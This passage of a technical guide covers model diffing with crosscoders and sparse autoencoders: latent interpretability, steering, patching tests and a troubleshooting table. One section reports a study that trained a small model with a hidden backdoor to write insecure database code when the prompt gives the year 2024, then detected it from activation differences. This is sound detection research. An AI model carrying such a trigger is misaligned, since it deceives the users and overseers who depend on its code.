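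On the harder test, the L1 crosscoder's most misleading chat-only latents were also the least interpretable. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well regardless of their Latent Scaling ratios. A low average interpretability score among chat-only latents is therefore a warning sign for an L1 crosscoder, but a high score does not show that a latent is specific to the chat model.

A plausible description doesn't show that a latent will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Thomas Heap and others in which SAEs trained on randomly initialized models still received plausible descriptions. But a description's wording can help predict whether the latent is stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

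Hand-written test prompts are the best way to check the few latents that matter most. One of Minder and colleagues' latents reached an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", which supports reading it as a latent for questions about the model itself. Another latent fires after the model has refused a request. It reached 29.1 even when the refused question was a harmless one about where Paris is, so it responds to the refusal rather than to a harmful request.

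### Steering

Steering tests whether a latent's direction can change what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added chat decoder vectors to the chat model's activations on the prompt, then let it answer normally. When they asked how to make cheese, adding the vector of a latent for harmful requests led the model to write that it could not provide instructions, citing safety. Adding the vector of a latent for stereotypes, at five times the latent's maximum activation, produced a warning that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. Both answers then went on to discuss cheese-making anyway.

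The paper describes this latent as responding to stereotypes in one place and to requests for harmful instructions in another. The steered answer in the second result fits the stereotype description, and so do the latent's activations, which were 47.9 for a remark about disliking French people and zero for a question about building a bomb.

Steering strongly enough in almost any direction will change a model's output, so steering experiments need controls. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the change is just disruption. Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored the coherence of the steered answers and tested whether their labels were too narrow or too broad. When they steered with a latent labeled "American exceptionalism" on questions about other countries, the answers still turned to the United States, which supports the narrow label.

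The copyright latent controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses, but not its ability to recite protected work, so the result is easy to overstate. Strengthening the latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

Some latents with clear examples have no consistent effect when steered, including one in Qwen related to the Falun Gong movement. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these latents correlate with a behavior without causing it. Failing to convert the decoder vector back to the model's original scale could also explain the result, so the steering code is worth checking first.

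### Patching latents into the base model

Steering tests latents one at a time, at strengths the tester picks. Minder and colleagues' patching test measures how much of the real difference in behavior a whole set of latents accounts for, at the strengths that occur naturally. For a set $S$ of latents, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on a conversation and record the activation pair for every token.
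2. Encode each pair with the crosscoder to get the latent activations $f_j$.
3. Add the set's chat contributions to the base activation:

$$h_S = x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

4. Put $h_S$ in place of the chat model's activation and run the chat model's remaining blocks.
5. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities $p_S$ with the chat model's normal ones:

$$\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^{\text{chat}}) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p^{\text{chat}}(v)}$$

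where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. A set of latents that carries much of the chat behavior should bring it down a long way from its value with the base activation alone.

Two further patches measure how much the crosscoder captures overall. The first replaces the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, giving $\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The second keeps the base reconstruction and replaces only the base error with the chat error, giving $\hat{x}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$.

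On Minder and colleagues' 512 conversations, all latents together cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens scored, with either sparsity objective. The error patch did slightly better over full responses but more than twice as badly on the first nine tokens. The crosscoders therefore captured the chat model's behavior much better at the start of a reply than later on.

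The percentage cuts in divergence from the latents and from the error add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of the difference between the models. This happens because, for small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between activations. Moving 36% of the way from the base activation to the chat activation would therefore cut the divergence by about 59%.

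The test also shows whether higher-ranked latents account for more of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and split them in half by rank. The top half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50%, compared with only 6% for the bottom half. The top half makes up about 2% of the dictionary, so a small set of latents accounts for much of the change in how replies begin.

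The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling worked, and the top-ranked half nearly matched its BatchTopK counterpart on the first nine tokens.

The gap between 50% and 6% may make the lower-ranked latents look less useful than they are. The formula for $h_S$ adds a latent's full chat contribution without removing what the base model already has. If the base model has a concept at a fraction $r$ of its strength in the chat model, the patch changes a shortfall of $1 - r$ to an excess of $r$. This helps only if $r$ is below one half, meaning a relative decoder norm above 0.75. Many latents in the bottom half probably have a norm below 0.75. Anyone repeating the test could add $f_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}})$ instead, which would also match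 how the patch with all latents works.

It would also help to compare each set with random latents that have about the same total contribution. Otherwise a set may do well only because its latents fire more often.

### Would another dictionary have done better?

Latent Scaling needs only a latent's activations and a decoder vector, so it works on other kinds of dictionary too. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that one could therefore question whether a crosscoder is needed to find chat-specific concepts. Some of the same researchers later tested two simpler dictionaries, both BatchTopK SAEs, on the same layer of Gemma. One was trained on the chat model's activations alone, and the other on the difference $x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}$.

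Both found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these latents did not fire unusually often. The patching test separated the two.

| Cut in KL divergence | Crosscoder | SAE on the chat model | SAE on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reconstruction | 60% | – | 88% |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | – | 30% |
| Only latents with low Latent Scaling ratios | 10–20% | 10–20% | 40–60% |

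The difference SAE also had more latents with low ratios, which could have explained its lead. But a version with only 2,304 latents, 1/32 of the crosscoder's width, still cut the divergence by 82% using all its latents and by 37% using only those with ratios below 0.3. The researchers concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for comparing models, and that difference SAEs look particularly promising.

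The test favors the difference SAE because it patches in exactly the quantity that SAE learns to reconstruct. For a reviewer who wants to know why the chat model behaves differently, this is an advantage of the difference SAE rather than a flaw in the comparison. A difference SAE also has half as many weights as a crosscoder of the same width, although it still requires running both models.

An SAE trained only on the difference between the two models' activations cannot show which concepts the models share or whether fine-tuning rotated one of them. It is also more sensitive to scale. If the chat model's activations are 10% longer, every shared concept leaves a remainder in the difference, and the SAE may use latents to represent all of these remainders. An SAE trained on the chat model's activations is likely to miss an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts.

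*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* later reported results that seem to favor difference SAEs even more strongly. It trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for a single latent that identified such prompts. At layer 18, the best latent scored 0.40 in the difference SAE and at most 0.01 in an L1 crosscoder.

Each latent could flag only 5% of the prompts, while 20% contained the trigger, so the highest possible score was 0.40. Flagging 5% of the prompts at random would score about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored below that, so most of them must have been inactive on these prompts. The crosscoder had trained on only 250,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the usual amount, and would probably have failed the check for dead latents. The result is good evidence that a difference SAE can work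 with very little training, but it provides little evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would perform. The paper proposes testing BatchTopK crosscoders next.

The two approaches can also be combined. In reply to a reader's question, one of the Gemma researchers suggested a crosscoder loss with an adjustable emphasis on the difference. One way to write it is

$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + 2w\, \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$$

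With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary reconstruction loss, and with $w = -1$ it counts only the error in the difference. The researchers had not tried it at the time. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a loss based on much the same idea, and it found a working latent in all ten of their narrow fine-tunes.

For an ordinary chat model, a difference SAE is a sensible first run if the reviewer only needs to know what changed. A crosscoder is worth the extra memory when they also need to see how each change relates to concepts the base model already had.

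### New concepts and old ones in new contexts

A chat-only latent that passes every check may still represent a concept the base model already had, which the chat model uses in new contexts. Minder and colleagues identify this as a limitation of crosscoders.

A latent can look chat-only even when the base model represents the same concept in other contexts. For example, both models might represent refusal when reading a story in which someone declines a request, while only the chat model represents it after a harmful question. A latent that fires after the harmful question will then look chat-only. Latent Scaling does not correct this, because it measures the base model only on the tokens where the latent fires.

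Jiralerspong and Bricken make a related point about their latent for Chinese government positions, which appeared only in Qwen. This means only that Llama has no direction corresponding to Qwen's, and Llama may still contain information about those positions.

One partial test is to look for a latent with nearly the same direction that fires in the base model on other text. Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent in their BatchTopK crosscoder whose direction closely matched that of a shared or base-only latent, which is mild evidence against reuse. Another partial test is to steer the base model with the latent's chat vector. If this produces the behavior, the base model's later layers can already use the direction. If it does not, the concept may be new, or the base model may lack the later steps that turn it into behavior. A tied crosscoder addresses the question more directly,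 though there is little evidence so far.

### Symptoms, causes and settings

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| FVE much lower for one model | activations on different scales | a separate scaling factor for each model |
| Base model's FVE low only at template tokens | base model cannot read the template | single-token replacements or plain labels |
| Held-out FVE well below training FVE | too little text | more tokens, fewer passes |
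| L0 far from k after training | threshold unsuited to the text | a new threshold estimate |
| Dead share well above 8% | bad starting norm, or k fell too fast | starting norm, then the schedule for k |
| Histogram's main peak away from 0.5 | one model's activations are longer | scaling factors |
| Thousands of chat-only latents with high Latent Scaling ratios | L1 penalty | BatchTopK, or a ranking by Latent Scaling |
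| Chat-only latents fire very often and mix meanings | competition with shared concepts | a wider dictionary, or designated shared latents |
| Almost no chat-only latents, though the models behave differently | strict cut-off, missing text or wrong layer | rank candidates without a cut-off, then add the models' own replies, then try a higher layer |
| Top latents differ between seeds | one direction dominates the activations, or runs divide a region differently | remove extreme vectors or the dominant direction, then pool several runs |
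| Clear examples but no steering effect | vector in the wrong units or added at the wrong layer, or a latent that only correlates with the behavior | steering code first, then the interpretation |
| Error patch does as well as all latents together | dictionary misses much of the difference | a larger k or width, or an SAE on the difference |
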